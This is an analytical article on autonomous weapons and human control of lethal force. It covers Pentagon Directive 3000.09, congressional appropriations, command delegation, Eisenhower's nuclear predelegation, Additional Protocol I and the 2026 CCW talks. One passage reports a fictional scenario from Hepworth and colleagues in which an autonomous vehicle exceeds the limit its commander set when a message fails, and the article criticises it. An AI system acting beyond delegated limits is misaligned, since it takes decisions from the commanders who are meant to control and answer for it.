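# Non-delegable human control of military AI weapons and legislative limits on their funding

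## What it means to delegate a decision to a weapon

Non-delegable human control is the principle that certain decisions about lethal force belong to a human commander, who may not delegate them to a machine. Legislative limits on funding are rules set by a parliament or congress on how long the money for a weapon lasts, what conditions come with it and who handles it. Both are ways of keeping armed AI under human and civilian control, and both were in dispute in the United States in 2026. A presidential memorandum of 5 June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Much of the argument is about what a person gives up when a weapon picks its own target.

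### Types of system

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), an internal US Department of Defense policy also called Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Engaging a target means using the weapon against it. The definition includes weapons that an operator can watch and override, as long as they can act without the operator's input.

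The Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) builds, is a long-standing example. It is a loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. The Harpy finds radars by their emissions. IAI's sales brochure, *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025), calls it "fully autonomous", and IAI's website says crews can launch it "without prior intelligence on the target's location". These sales claims deserve some suspicion. *Between Killer Robots and Flawless AI*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), says that the Harpy attacks only inside a holding area and a radio-frequency range that a human operator has chosen beforehand, and that it cannot learn or change its own rules.

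The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon by the operator's role in choosing targets, not by the weapon's technical sophistication. The Harpy arguably meets that definition. CSIS analysts use a stricter category, "true end-to-end" autonomy, for a machine that receives a goal and works out its own route, target and method of attack, and they think nobody has fielded one.

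A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets, or specific target groups, that a human has already selected. The Switchblade 600, an anti-armour loitering munition, is semi-autonomous in its usual mode. AeroVironment's *Switchblade 600 Datasheet* lists a tablet with "Tap-to-Target" guidance and a feature for waving the munition off. Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, reports that earlier versions could keep chasing a selected target after losing the data link, although human pilots flew them until the final dive.

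Whether an engagement is autonomous depends on whether a person chose the specific target, not on whether anyone supervises the weapon after launch. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes a pilot who believes an enemy radar is at a certain spot and fires a missile at it. Partway through the flight, the missile turns on its seeker, finds a radar and destroys it. Nobody controls the missile after launch, and the radar might be on the roof of a school. The missile still counts as semi-autonomous because a person had that radar in mind. If a Harpy destroyed the same radar during a general search, the engagement would be autonomous.

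AI decision support is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets for a human, who then decides. The main American example is the US military's Maven Smart System, which the deputy secretary of defense made a formal acquisition programme in March 2026. Maven does not fire weapons, but the CSIS analysts want the legal definition of an autonomous weapon to cover this kind of software. They argue that a program that assigns targets to drones and determines when to strike is selecting and engaging targets in the directive's sense. They expect such programs to run without an operator soon, but they say Maven is still some way from this because its makers built it for intelligence and targeting, and it does not yet direct thousands of unmanned craft in real time.

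These labels often describe how a weapon is used rather than the weapon itself. IAI sells the smaller Mini Harpy as "Fully Autonomous & MITL" (man in the loop). After a 2021 UN report on the possible use of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya, some analysts concluded that the drone had hunted retreating forces with no data link to an operator. Its maker, STM, describes precision strike as a human operator's job and disputes that conclusion, and the drone's hardware alone cannot show how it was used.

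### An imagined mission

Suppose a battalion commander sends twenty loitering munitions into an area ten kilometres square for two hours to destroy air-defence radars. Like the Harpy, the munitions search for radar emissions, and enemy jamming can cut each one's data link to its operator. Such a mission would require only a modest step beyond what armies are buying. DefenseScoop's *Army awards deal to AV for new Switchblade 400 kamikaze drone* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the US Army gave AeroVironment a prototype agreement for a new Switchblade, under a programme to strengthen the loitering munitions of its mobile brigade combat teams, which include battalions.

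The order contains at least seven decisions. The table shows who or what makes each one if the munitions select their own radar targets and if an operator selects the targets for them.

| Decision | What it settles | Autonomous use | Semi-autonomous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Destroy air-defence radars | Battalion commander, within the brigade's orders | Battalion commander, within the brigade's orders |
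| Area | The ten-kilometre box | Battalion commander | Battalion commander |
| Duration | Two hours | Battalion commander | Battalion commander |
| Target type | Emitters in a chosen frequency range | Battalion commander, with staff advice | Battalion commander, with staff advice |
| Particular target | This radar, at this spot | The munition's seeker and software | An operator |
| Moment of firing | When the dive begins | The munition's software | An operator, or the software after an operator has picked the radar |
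| Abort | Calling off an attack | An operator while the link works; after that, only limits fixed before launch | An operator while the link works; after that, only limits fixed before launch |

Only the row for who chooses the particular target separates the two versions. The timing of the shot does not, because the directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon automate it provided that an operator has kept control over the choice of target.

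Suppose twenty munitions are searching a hundred square kilometres, five for each, when a radar switches on beside a farmhouse seventy minutes into the flight. The commander approved this type of radar as a target but did not know about this one. Under the directive, approving a type is not enough to make the use semi-autonomous, because a "specific target group" has to be a discrete set, such as a particular formation of tanks, rather than a model of tank.

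In a variation of this case, a reconnaissance drone spots an air-defence battery with four radars before launch, and the commander names that battery as the target. The mission appears semi-autonomous because the battery looks like a specific target group. But the battery packs up and scatters while the munitions are on their way. Just Security describes a nearly identical case, in which a brigade launches a swarm at tanks that reconnaissance saw twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks disperse before it arrives. The directive leaves open whether the swarm may then search for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If that search ended in an unlawful strike, it would also be unclear how far the commander who approved the original target could be held to account.

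The abort row has a more practical weakness, which is that an operator can stop an attack only while the communications link works. In a statement on the Mini Harpy carried by Janes, a defence publisher, IAI promised operators control "up to the last moment", including the power to stop an attack at any stage. Yet the expected attraction of autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service, is that they could operate where communications are poor or absent. Over a jammed area, the only control left is whatever the commander fixed in advance. The directive requires a weapon that cannot complete its engagement within the intended time and area to break off or ask an operator for more input, but without a link it can only break off.

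### Four meanings of "non-delegable"

A commander can often pass down authority, which is the right to decide and give orders, but remains responsible for the result. If the battalion commander lets a captain draw the box, both officers answer for where it lies. If a munition chooses the radar, nobody new becomes answerable, because a munition cannot be tried in court. People use "delegate" for both acts, which is one reason why those who agree that control of weapons is "non-delegable" can want quite different things.

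Some of them mean a responsibility rule, under which a human answers for whatever the machine does. The Department of Defense has a principle of this kind, under which its personnel exercise judgment and care "while remaining responsible" for the AI they use. The imagined mission can fully satisfy such a rule, because the commander answers for all twenty munitions even though software chooses every radar they hit.

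Military organisations also use rank rules, which forbid delegating authority below a given level. Suppose the division has reserved strikes on air-defence radars for battalion commanders and above. The autonomous mission complies because a battalion commander ordered it. A sergeant who approves each dive on her own authority breaks the rule, even though a person now looks at every target.

The sergeant does satisfy a human-decision rule, which forbids leaving the choice of a particular target to a machine, but the autonomous mission violates it. The United States has no such rule, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, though many people assume it does, and officials and think tanks often cite one. The directive asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is a looser standard.

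Finally, there is the physical lock, which prevents a weapon from attacking until a human does something. Engineers can build a lock that works perfectly, and the human-decision rule can still fail. For example, if each munition stays inert until it receives an operator's code, the operator could send the code once, at launch, to all twenty. A human would have released every weapon, but the munitions would still select which radars to attack.

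Conversely, suppose the munitions have an autonomous mode and the operator has orders never to use it. The human-decision rule then holds only as long as she obeys, because no technical lock enforces it. Anduril's Altius drones may be a similar real case. Anduril has marketed them as able to carry out a whole mission under supervision, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each target. Just Security attributes this to both the system's design and standard operating procedure. It is hard to tell from outside how much depends on each, which matters a good deal because an order may be enough to change a procedure.

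### Money and consent

Congress controls American military spending in two steps. First, an authorisation is a law that sets up or permits a programme and recommends its funding; the yearly one for defence is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Second, an appropriation is a law that lets the executive commit public money to a stated purpose. A programme with an authorisation but no appropriation has no money to spend. Appropriated money has a period of availability, during which the executive may make new commitments. If Congress appropriated money for loitering munitions in fiscal year 2027 and made it available for two years, the Army could sign new contracts until 30 September 2028. After that, it could use the money only to pay for what it had already ordered. The Constitution sets a two-year limit on appropriations to raise and support armies. The Senate Armed Services Committee's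 NDAA for fiscal 2027 includes a clause that would authorise a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Authorisations can also impose duties, as the fiscal 2025 act does by requiring the secretary of defense to report to Congress every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

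One argument for a legislature to limit funding, rather than simply require a human decision, starts from the number of people a strike needs. CSIS analysts count three to six people in a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with a single small piloted drone, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander who decides whether to engage. Twenty such strikes, each with its own crew, would occupy 60 to 120 people, while the imagined mission might need a commander, a few staff and a launch team. Each person involved can refuse an unlawful order, stall or tell somebody about it, so a smaller force means fewer people have to go along with such an order.

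A human-decision rule only partly fixes this, because one willing sergeant can approve all twenty dives. When an appropriation expires, the programme gets no new money unless a majority of several hundred elected legislators vote to renew it. The Army can still use the munitions it already owns, however, and for those the human-decision rule is the limit that matters. The better reason for having both limits is that they cover different stages of a weapon's life.

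The headcount argument has limits. Its figures are for small piloted drones in Ukraine, and an autonomous force would still need mechanics, programmers and factory workers, some of whom could object too. The president's own party may also control the legislature. And there are strong reasons to want fewer people at the front. When an American F-15E went down over Iran in April 2026, rescuing its two-person crew took 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel.

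Voters seem to draw roughly the same line as the human-decision rule. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany, about six military uses of AI that differed in lethality and degree of automation. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country, but respondents did not categorically oppose military AI. The survey measured support for uses of AI, though, and a person who dislikes autonomous killing may still not want Congress to cut off its funding.

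The Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group began in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million, and the request for fiscal 2027 was about $54 billion, roughly 240 times as much. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, as reported in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. His memorandum sets out a path to establishing the command by October 2027. The president can establish it under existing law and need only notify Congress within 60 days, according to the National Law Review, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth described may require a new law.

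## What military commanders may and may not delegate

A battalion commander who launches twenty loitering munitions is using authority that her superiors have delegated to her. In the United States, that authority starts with the president and passes through the secretary of defense to a combatant commander, the senior officer in charge of American forces in a region or for a function such as nuclear deterrence. The armed services supply the forces that combatant commanders direct. For example, US Naval Forces Central Command belongs to the Navy but is subordinate to the combatant commander for the Middle East, according to the Congressional Research Service. Below the combatant commander, each commander decides how much authority to delegate.

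### Levels of command authority

Combatant command is the highest level of military authority. The Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) defines it as "Nontransferable command authority, which cannot be delegated", covering organising forces, assigning tasks, choosing objectives and directing operations, training and logistics. The authority comes from section 164 of Title 10 of the US Code, but the official text on govinfo also lists "assigning command functions to subordinate commanders" among the command functions. The two are consistent because a combatant commander can assign a function to a subordinate, such as running an air campaign, but cannot transfer the combatant command itself.

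Operational control is the authority to organise and employ forces for a mission, and commanders can delegate it. The U.S. Army's *Understanding OPCON* describes it as the authority normally transferred when one combatant command lends forces to another. Marines from Pacific Command came under Central Command's operational control for their tours in Iraq and Afghanistan. Only the president or the secretary of defense can authorise such a transfer.

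Tactical control is narrower. *Joint Staff Organization*, an old Army course text, describes it as detailed and usually local direction of movements, which commanders at any echelon may exercise. Tactical control gives them no power over organisation, administration or supply. If the battalion borrowed its munitions from a neighbouring unit, its commander could direct where they flew but could not reorganise that unit.

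The ban on delegating combatant command helps advocates of human control less than its wording suggests. It settles who is in charge of the forces but does not reserve any decision to kill. A combatant commander can keep all of that authority and still let a captain approve lethal strikes. Section 164 also applies "unless otherwise directed by the President or the Secretary of Defense", in the words of the U.S. Code (2011). The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Capstone Series* describes joint doctrine as "official advice" and treats the commander's judgment as paramount. That latitude would not let a combatant commander delegate authority that the statute vests only in him, but his civilian superiors could change how much of it he has.

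American joint doctrine has long held that commanders may delegate the authority to accomplish a mission but may not absolve themselves of responsibility for it.

### Withheld authority

Because commanders can delegate authority to use force, they control force largely by withholding some of that authority. Rules of engagement are orders about when, where and against whom troops may use force. They typically let soldiers defend themselves without asking permission, but reserve approval of certain planned attacks for a named level of command. For instance, a division might let battalion commanders approve strikes on air-defence radars in open country but require its own approval for strikes inside a city.

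Commanders can also withhold authority based on the expected harm to civilians. Before a strike, staff estimate how many civilians it is likely to kill, and if the estimate exceeds a set number, the decision goes to someone more senior. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American air commanders needed the defense secretary's approval for any strike they expected to kill more than thirty civilians. In July 2003, The New York Times reported that they had proposed more than fifty such strikes and received approval for all of them.

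A threshold also depends on somebody noticing that a case has crossed it. Suppose the battalion commander may approve only strikes that her staff expect to kill no civilians. A captain who sees washing on the line at the farmhouse beside the radar knows that the decision is no longer his and calls headquarters. A munition that homes on radio emissions cannot detect the washing, and over a jammed area it could not contact headquarters. To respect the threshold, the commander would have to estimate the harm for the whole ten-kilometre box before launch and exclude the parts where people live. If her map omitted the farmhouse, no later check would catch the mistake.

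### Mission command

Troops in battle often have neither the time nor a working radio to call headquarters. Many armies therefore practise mission command, in which a commander sets the purpose, the desired outcome and the acceptable risk, and leaves the method to subordinates. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice back about 150 years to the Prussian Army. NATO has made it its overarching command philosophy, though members apply it quite differently.

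The central tool is the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and intended outcome. In the Department of Defense's definition, it helps subordinates to act "without further orders, even when the operation does not unfold as planned". Suppose a brigade commander tells a company to seize a bridge by dawn so that tanks can cross the river. The company finds the bridge destroyed, but there is a ford upstream. A captain who knows the order's purpose can secure the ford instead of waiting for new orders.

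Australian doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues use as their main model, calls this "disciplined initiative" and makes it a duty. It also requires the commander to trust that the captain is competent, and the captain to trust that she will stand by him if a reasonable decision turns out badly. Mission command gives him more choice of method, but not authority that a superior has withheld. If shelling the village next to the ford needs the brigade commander's approval, the captain still needs that approval when the radio is dead.

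### Advance authority to use nuclear weapons

The decision to use a nuclear weapon may seem the least likely to be delegated. A president considering it would hear about the military prospects and the diplomatic and legal consequences, according to a paper that The Republic of Agora (2025) reposted. The defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the relevant combatant commanders would probably advise the president, who alone would decide.

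In the 1950s, however, President Dwight Eisenhower gave some of that authority to his commanders in advance, starting mid-decade with nuclear weapons for defending American airspace. In May 1957 he signed a broader authorisation. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, the February version published by President and the Bomb, left it to the president to determine any authorisation "given in advance". After the signing, officials spent more than two years turning the authorisation into instructions, which Eisenhower approved in late 1959. The public had no documentary proof until 1998, when the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified records, released *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority*.

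Burr (2001), in his edition of the instructions, explains that the commanders with this authority included the heads of Strategic Air Command, which ran the bomber force, and of the European and Atlantic commands. The actions they could take depended on the attack. The table is based on the National Security Archive's account of a White House summary written in 1964, when the rules were essentially unchanged.

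| Situation | What a senior commander could do | Duty to consult the president |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening military targets in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas, such as incoming bombers | Use nuclear weapons against them | None |
| Soviet attack on American forces abroad | Use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, but not automatically against Soviet territory | Make every effort to consult, consistent with preserving the command |
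| Soviet strategic attack on the United States | The head of Strategic Air Command could order an attack on Soviet territory | Same duty; he could act if he could not reach the president |

The main reason was time, because a surprise attack could destroy American forces or kill the president before anyone could get an order out. The 1959 instructions, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, described a first strike after which "immediate communications have become impossible" between the president and defence officials. The authority lasted only until a commander could reach the president or a successor. But it did not require the enemy to have used nuclear weapons. If Warsaw Pact troops had overwhelmed American forces in West Germany with conventional weapons, the European commander could have used nuclear ones first. Eisenhower had reservations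 about this, but Burr thinks he tolerated the risk because he expected the Soviets to avoid a war that would destroy them.

Eisenhower also tried hard to limit the authority he had delegated to use nuclear weapons. He tightened the draft instructions so that nobody would assume that authority "through accident or misinformation". In June 1958 he told officials that delegating it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". That December he objected to letting top commanders pass it on without his specific approval, for example to the Seventh Army's commander in Europe. Only six or seven commanders were to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. These limits relied on obedience, because American nuclear weapons had no coded locks until the 1960s.

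President Kennedy tacitly kept Eisenhower's arrangement, and President Johnson approved essentially the same instructions in March 1964. When Barry Goldwater, his opponent in that year's election, raised the subject, Johnson denied that commanders had any such authority. Johnson's national security adviser suggested a public statement in case Eisenhower accused the president of deception, but Johnson did not correct the record. The Justice Department has issued opinions on what a president may delegate, but secrecy kept this delegation out of public debate until the early 1980s. In 1998 unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times that parts of it still existed.

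Eisenhower set aside the principle that only the president may decide because he believed that waiting for the president could be fatal. A rule against delegating to machines would face the same pressure if it rested only on the executive's restraint. The comparison has limits, because Eisenhower delegated to a few senior officers he trusted, any of whom could have declined to fire. Air defence came closest to delegating the decision to a machine. The National Security Archive describes the permitted use there as "almost automatic", and its *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) reports that American war plans involved thousands of air-defence weapons. Eisenhower delegated most freely in air defence, where there was little time to decide, and he thought such use "a very much less serious matter" because the targets would be some distance from civilians.

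### Whether a machine can be a delegate

Hepworth and colleagues argue that a machine can receive authority much as a subordinate officer does. They want to replace "meaningful human control", a common phrase in debates about autonomous weapons, with "meaningful human command". They take "control" to mean that a person oversees a system directly and can intervene. Under "command", a commander states her intent in a form the machine can process and lets it choose the method. The machine may even divide the task and delegate the parts to other machines. Hepworth and colleagues think constant supervision gives an enemy communications links to attack and loses the speed that makes autonomy useful. They also point out that armies already assign responsibility through command, so people remain responsible for the decision to deploy a machine.

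Hepworth and colleagues credit the term to Devitt (2023), who proposed advance control directives, modelled on the instructions patients leave about their medical care. These directives would set out bounded actions for an autonomous system across a range of situations. Eisenhower's instructions had a similar form. Hepworth and colleagues would delegate considerably more, because they would let the machine interpret a purpose.

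In their fictional example, an unarmed ground vehicle carries an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander picks one of three routes and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. If a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey, the vehicle must notify her and recommend what to do. It slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2–3% and is within the limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, which fails to get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour once she hears about it.

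Hepworth and colleagues present this as what a good human subordinate would do, and they may be right in the case of a casualty. But the vehicle went beyond what the commander had delegated, and it did so because nobody could answer. If a loitering munition worked the same way, it might leave the ten-kilometre box to reach a radar because its commander wanted radars destroyed. The Pentagon's directive would require it to break off instead. Eisenhower also gave his commanders more freedom when communications failed, but he had approved the terms beforehand.

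The evidence that machines are ready for this is thin. In a 2020 assessment that Hepworth and colleagues revisit, Robert Bunker judged that mutual trust does not apply to machines and gave a "Yes and No" for shared understanding, commander's intent, orders and initiative. Hepworth and colleagues agree with him about trust but change the other four to "Yes", with qualifications for understanding and initiative. They cite recent advances in AI, but much of their case comes from the ambulance story, a fictional scenario in which they chose to have the vehicle succeed. They concede that researchers have not measured, formalised or even defined machine understanding, which makes their "Yes" for shared understanding hard to accept.

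The opposing view is that only a person can receive authority, because the recipient has to be able to understand it, refuse to use it and face punishment for abusing it. A captain needs to understand the purpose of his limits to recognise a case that nobody foresaw. He needs to be able to refuse because soldiers must disobey plainly unlawful orders. The prospect of punishment gives him a reason to stay within his limits. A munition may abort an attack, but only by following a rule that its designers or operators set earlier. On this view, the commander has used a weapon, as an engineer does when laying a mine, and has delegated nothing to it.

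Human delegates often fall short of this standard too. A frightened nineteen-year-old may not understand the commander's purpose, and soldiers rarely refuse orders. But a soldier can ask what an order means, and a court can try him for what he does. Hepworth and colleagues would reply that the machine need not be accountable because people still are. That seems right, but it also makes the machine seem more like equipment than a captain.

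Whether the munitions are treated as the battalion commander's delegates or as weapons affects what she may do. If they are delegates, she might meet her duty by giving them a lawful purpose and sensible limits. If they are weapons, every strike they could make counts as hers, and she needs authority for the most serious of them before launch. Suppose she may not approve strikes expected to kill civilians, and her staff think a munition might hit a radar next to an occupied house. If the munitions are weapons, she would have to shrink the area where they may strike, put an operator in charge of choosing targets or ask the brigade for permission. Treating them as weapons fits the limits on her own authority better, because otherwise she could launch a machine to carry out strikes that she had no authority to order.

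## Whether the laws of war require a human to decide

A superior can expand a battalion commander's authority but cannot release her from the laws of war, also called international humanitarian law. The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed but never ratified the protocol, though it accepts the principles of distinction and proportionality as binding on its forces. The protocol does not mention weapons that select their own targets, and governments disagree about what it requires of the people who use them.

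### The rules of attack

Suppose the commander's twenty munitions are forty minutes into their two-hour search for air-defence radars. Three buses carrying evacuees enter the ten-kilometre box and stop beside a lorry with a radar on its roof. The radar switches on, and one of the munitions, whose seeker cannot detect the buses, turns towards it.

Distinction is the rule that attackers may aim only at military targets, never at civilians or civilian property. This strike would comply because the munition is heading for the radar. For radars, the commander can do most of the necessary checking before launch. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains that radars, tanks and warships are military "by nature", so they are unlikely to have become civilian objects by the time a weapon strikes. It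 contrasts them with a bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to civilian use. The commander would still have to check whether the box contains any civilian radars, such as one at an airfield, that transmit in the frequency range she chose.

People are harder to classify in advance. A soldier who was a lawful target at launch may have surrendered by the time the weapon reaches him, and killing him would then be a crime. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law. Distinguishing lawful human targets from unlawful ones seems to require judgement at the moment of firing.

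Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage she anticipates. She can apply the rule before launch because it compares expectations. At treaty talks in Geneva in September 2026, Singapore's delegation called the legal standard "prospective and not of perfect prediction", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). If the commander had good reason to think the road would stay empty, the deaths of the evacuees would not make her launch unlawful.

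However, her estimate becomes less reliable the longer the munitions fly. A convoy travelling at 30 kilometres an hour can reach the box from 60 kilometres away within the two hours. An artillery shell is in the air for about a minute, during which the same convoy would cover 500 metres. The commander therefore has to predict traffic across a much larger area than a gunner does. The military advantage can also change. If an earlier munition has wrecked the battery's launchers, destroying one of its radars may gain her very little.

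The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets and to choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm. Before launch, the commander can verify that a type of radar is military, but not that a particular radar has no civilians nearby. Under article 57 of the protocol, attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. If a drone pilot reports the buses while the data link works, an operator has to abort the attack, but nobody can do so if jamming has cut the link. The article does not specify whether a commander must keep the ability to call off an attack. Shells are lawful even though gunners cannot recall them, but a shell's flight is so short that little can become apparent during it.

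The number of judgments required depends on what counts as one attack. If the whole mission is a single attack, the commander judges it once, at launch. If each dive is a separate attack, somebody has to judge up to twenty, mostly against radars that nobody knew about beforehand. The protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which fits either view.

### Three readings of the law

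The ICRC and many states reason that because the rules bind people, people must make the judgements those rules require. In the United Nations transcript, Panama argues that distinction, proportionality and precaution require a great deal of human control and reasoning. Bangladesh warns against human involvement that is "merely remote or procedural".

The ICRC's own position is less demanding than these statements might suggest. It told the same meeting that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over a weapon. In its view, people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. The battalion commander might do this by shrinking the box, shortening the flight and capping the number of strikes, without choosing which radars to strike. The measures the ICRC supported set no maximum area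 or duration, so they do not settle whether two hours over a public road is too long.

The United States also holds that the rules bind people, but it draws a more permissive conclusion. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* treats distinction and proportionality as obligations on persons, so a weapon does not have to make legal judgements. A commander may use a weapon that selects its own targets if she can reasonably expect its effects to be lawful. In a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks, American officials said the aim was weapons that carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. They added that an operator who reflexively approves a machine's suggestions exercises little judgement, which is one reason the Pentagon's directive refers to human judgment instead of control.

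Britain and Canada take similar positions. In the United Nations transcript, Britain reads article 57 as requiring judgements about expected harm and military advantage, which armed forces apply by controlling the weapon and where they use it. Canada accepts direct or indirect control, before or during an attack. Under this reading, the commander's launch is lawful if she took reasonable care in judging that the road would be clear.

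A third group thinks existing law leaves gaps that only a treaty can fill. Austria said in September that states needed legal clarity to avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and the Stop Killer Robots coalition, called for a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ICRC partly belongs to this group. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting the others to objectives that are military by nature, and it describes such rules as additional to existing law.

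The American reading fits the protocol's text better on the narrow question of who must pick the target. The protocol places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack" but does not require one of them to select each object. The American reading is weaker on the duty to cancel an attack, which is hard to reconcile with a weapon that nobody can reach for two hours. Existing law therefore seems to limit how widely and how long the munitions may search, but it does not clearly forbid software from choosing a radar as a target. A general requirement that a human decide would have to come from new law.

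### Accountability without a rule on authority

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2019 its parties endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. One requires humans to retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

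Governments that otherwise disagree can accept this principle partly because it leaves their choice of weapons open. Like the Pentagon's responsibility rule, it establishes who is responsible for a strike but not whether a machine may choose the target, so the radar mission can satisfy it. Another of the 2019 principles allows human-machine interaction to take various forms and occur at various stages of a weapon's life, so people could set limits before launch and let the munitions choose targets within them.

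Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomes the continued recognition that accountability cannot pass to machines, but argues that people can be meaningfully accountable only if they have meaningful control. This argument has some merit, because it would be unfair to blame an officer for events she could not influence. But the battalion commander decides whether to launch, where and for how long, and it is reasonable to hold her to account for those decisions.

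### Command responsibility and the responsibility gap

A superior can be criminally liable for failing to stop subordinates' crimes. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to make commanders prevent, suppress and report violations by people under their control. Under article 86, a subordinate's violation does not absolve superiors who failed to take all feasible measures to prevent or punish it, if they knew of it or had information that should have enabled them to conclude that it was happening or about to happen. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court, covers military commanders who knew or should have known that forces under their effective control were committing crimes.

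The United States belongs to neither treaty, but it has enforced a similar doctrine. An American military commission sentenced General Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for failing to control Japanese troops in the Philippines, and in 1946 the Supreme Court refused to halt the case.

Command responsibility is hard to apply to machines because it depends on a subordinate's crime, and a munition cannot commit one. It could still apply to a brigade commander who knew that a subordinate battalion commander was planning an unlawful launch and did nothing to stop it. The battalion commander would be more directly liable, as the person who used the weapon.

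Some philosophers think that autonomous weapons nevertheless leave a responsibility gap, meaning harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument for this in 2007. Suppose a munition with learning software mistakes a hospital's weather radar for an air-defence radar. Blaming the programmers may be unfair if they warned the army that the software could make mistakes. Blaming the commander would be unfair because he or she could not predict this mistake, and punishing the munition would be meaningless. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons in war would be wrong, because fighting justly requires that somebody can be held responsible for the deaths.

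The best reply is that unpredictability is itself a foreseeable risk. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about civil liability for AI agents. Courts ask whether a person could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it came about, so somebody who deploys a system known to behave unpredictably cannot use its unpredictability as an excuse. The paper cites a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. By the same reasoning, a commander who launches munitions that she knows may misidentify radars has accepted that risk, and she should limit it or not launch them.

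This reply works better for negligence than for war crimes. The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, so a commander who was merely careless about the weather radar would probably not be guilty under it. The same gap exists when humans make the decision. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The US military found that some personnel had violated the laws of war. It disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, on the grounds that nobody had intended to hit a hospital. Autonomous weapons could make such cases more common, which may be a good reason to make reckless use a crime. A state is also responsible for violations by its armed forces whether or not a court convicts an individual.

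### The experts' report of September 2026

The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block an agreement. Their group of governmental experts met for thirty days over three years. On 4 September 2026 it adopted a set of elements for a possible instrument, without deciding whether the instrument should be legally binding.

The experts' argument about human control was partly about word order. Reuters reported in March, in an article carried by ThePrint, that drafts had proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control". In September the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, changed the phrase to "control and human judgment", and he used the new wording to describe the adopted report. The order mattered to Israel because it feared that "human judgment and control", read as a single concept, would suggest that people must keep controlling a weapon while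 it operates. Israel said that people could also exercise judgement through a system's design, its operating parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate it.

Singapore objected to a proposal that humans remain able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. It gave the example of air defence, where missiles may arrive within seconds and a person would have no time to intervene meaningfully. That is a good reason to exempt air defence, but a weaker reason to exempt munitions that search for targets for two hours.

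A few hours before the adoption, Türkiye stated its interpretation of the text, according to another United Nations transcript. It understood the wording to create no new legal standard, to require no constant direct control, and to permit autonomous functions within limits that a human had already authorised. Its reservations do not bind the other parties, but they show how much room for interpretation the agreed wording leaves. The battalion commander could plausibly claim to have exercised "control and human judgment" by fixing the box, the duration and the type of radar.

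The experts were more precise about which weapons they meant. In den Bosch told delegates that the definition depended on what a system could do, regardless of what its designers had intended. It excluded some weapons used against a "specific group of targets", which he described, much as the Pentagon's directive does, as a group the attackers have selected themselves. Under this definition, the commander's munitions are autonomous.

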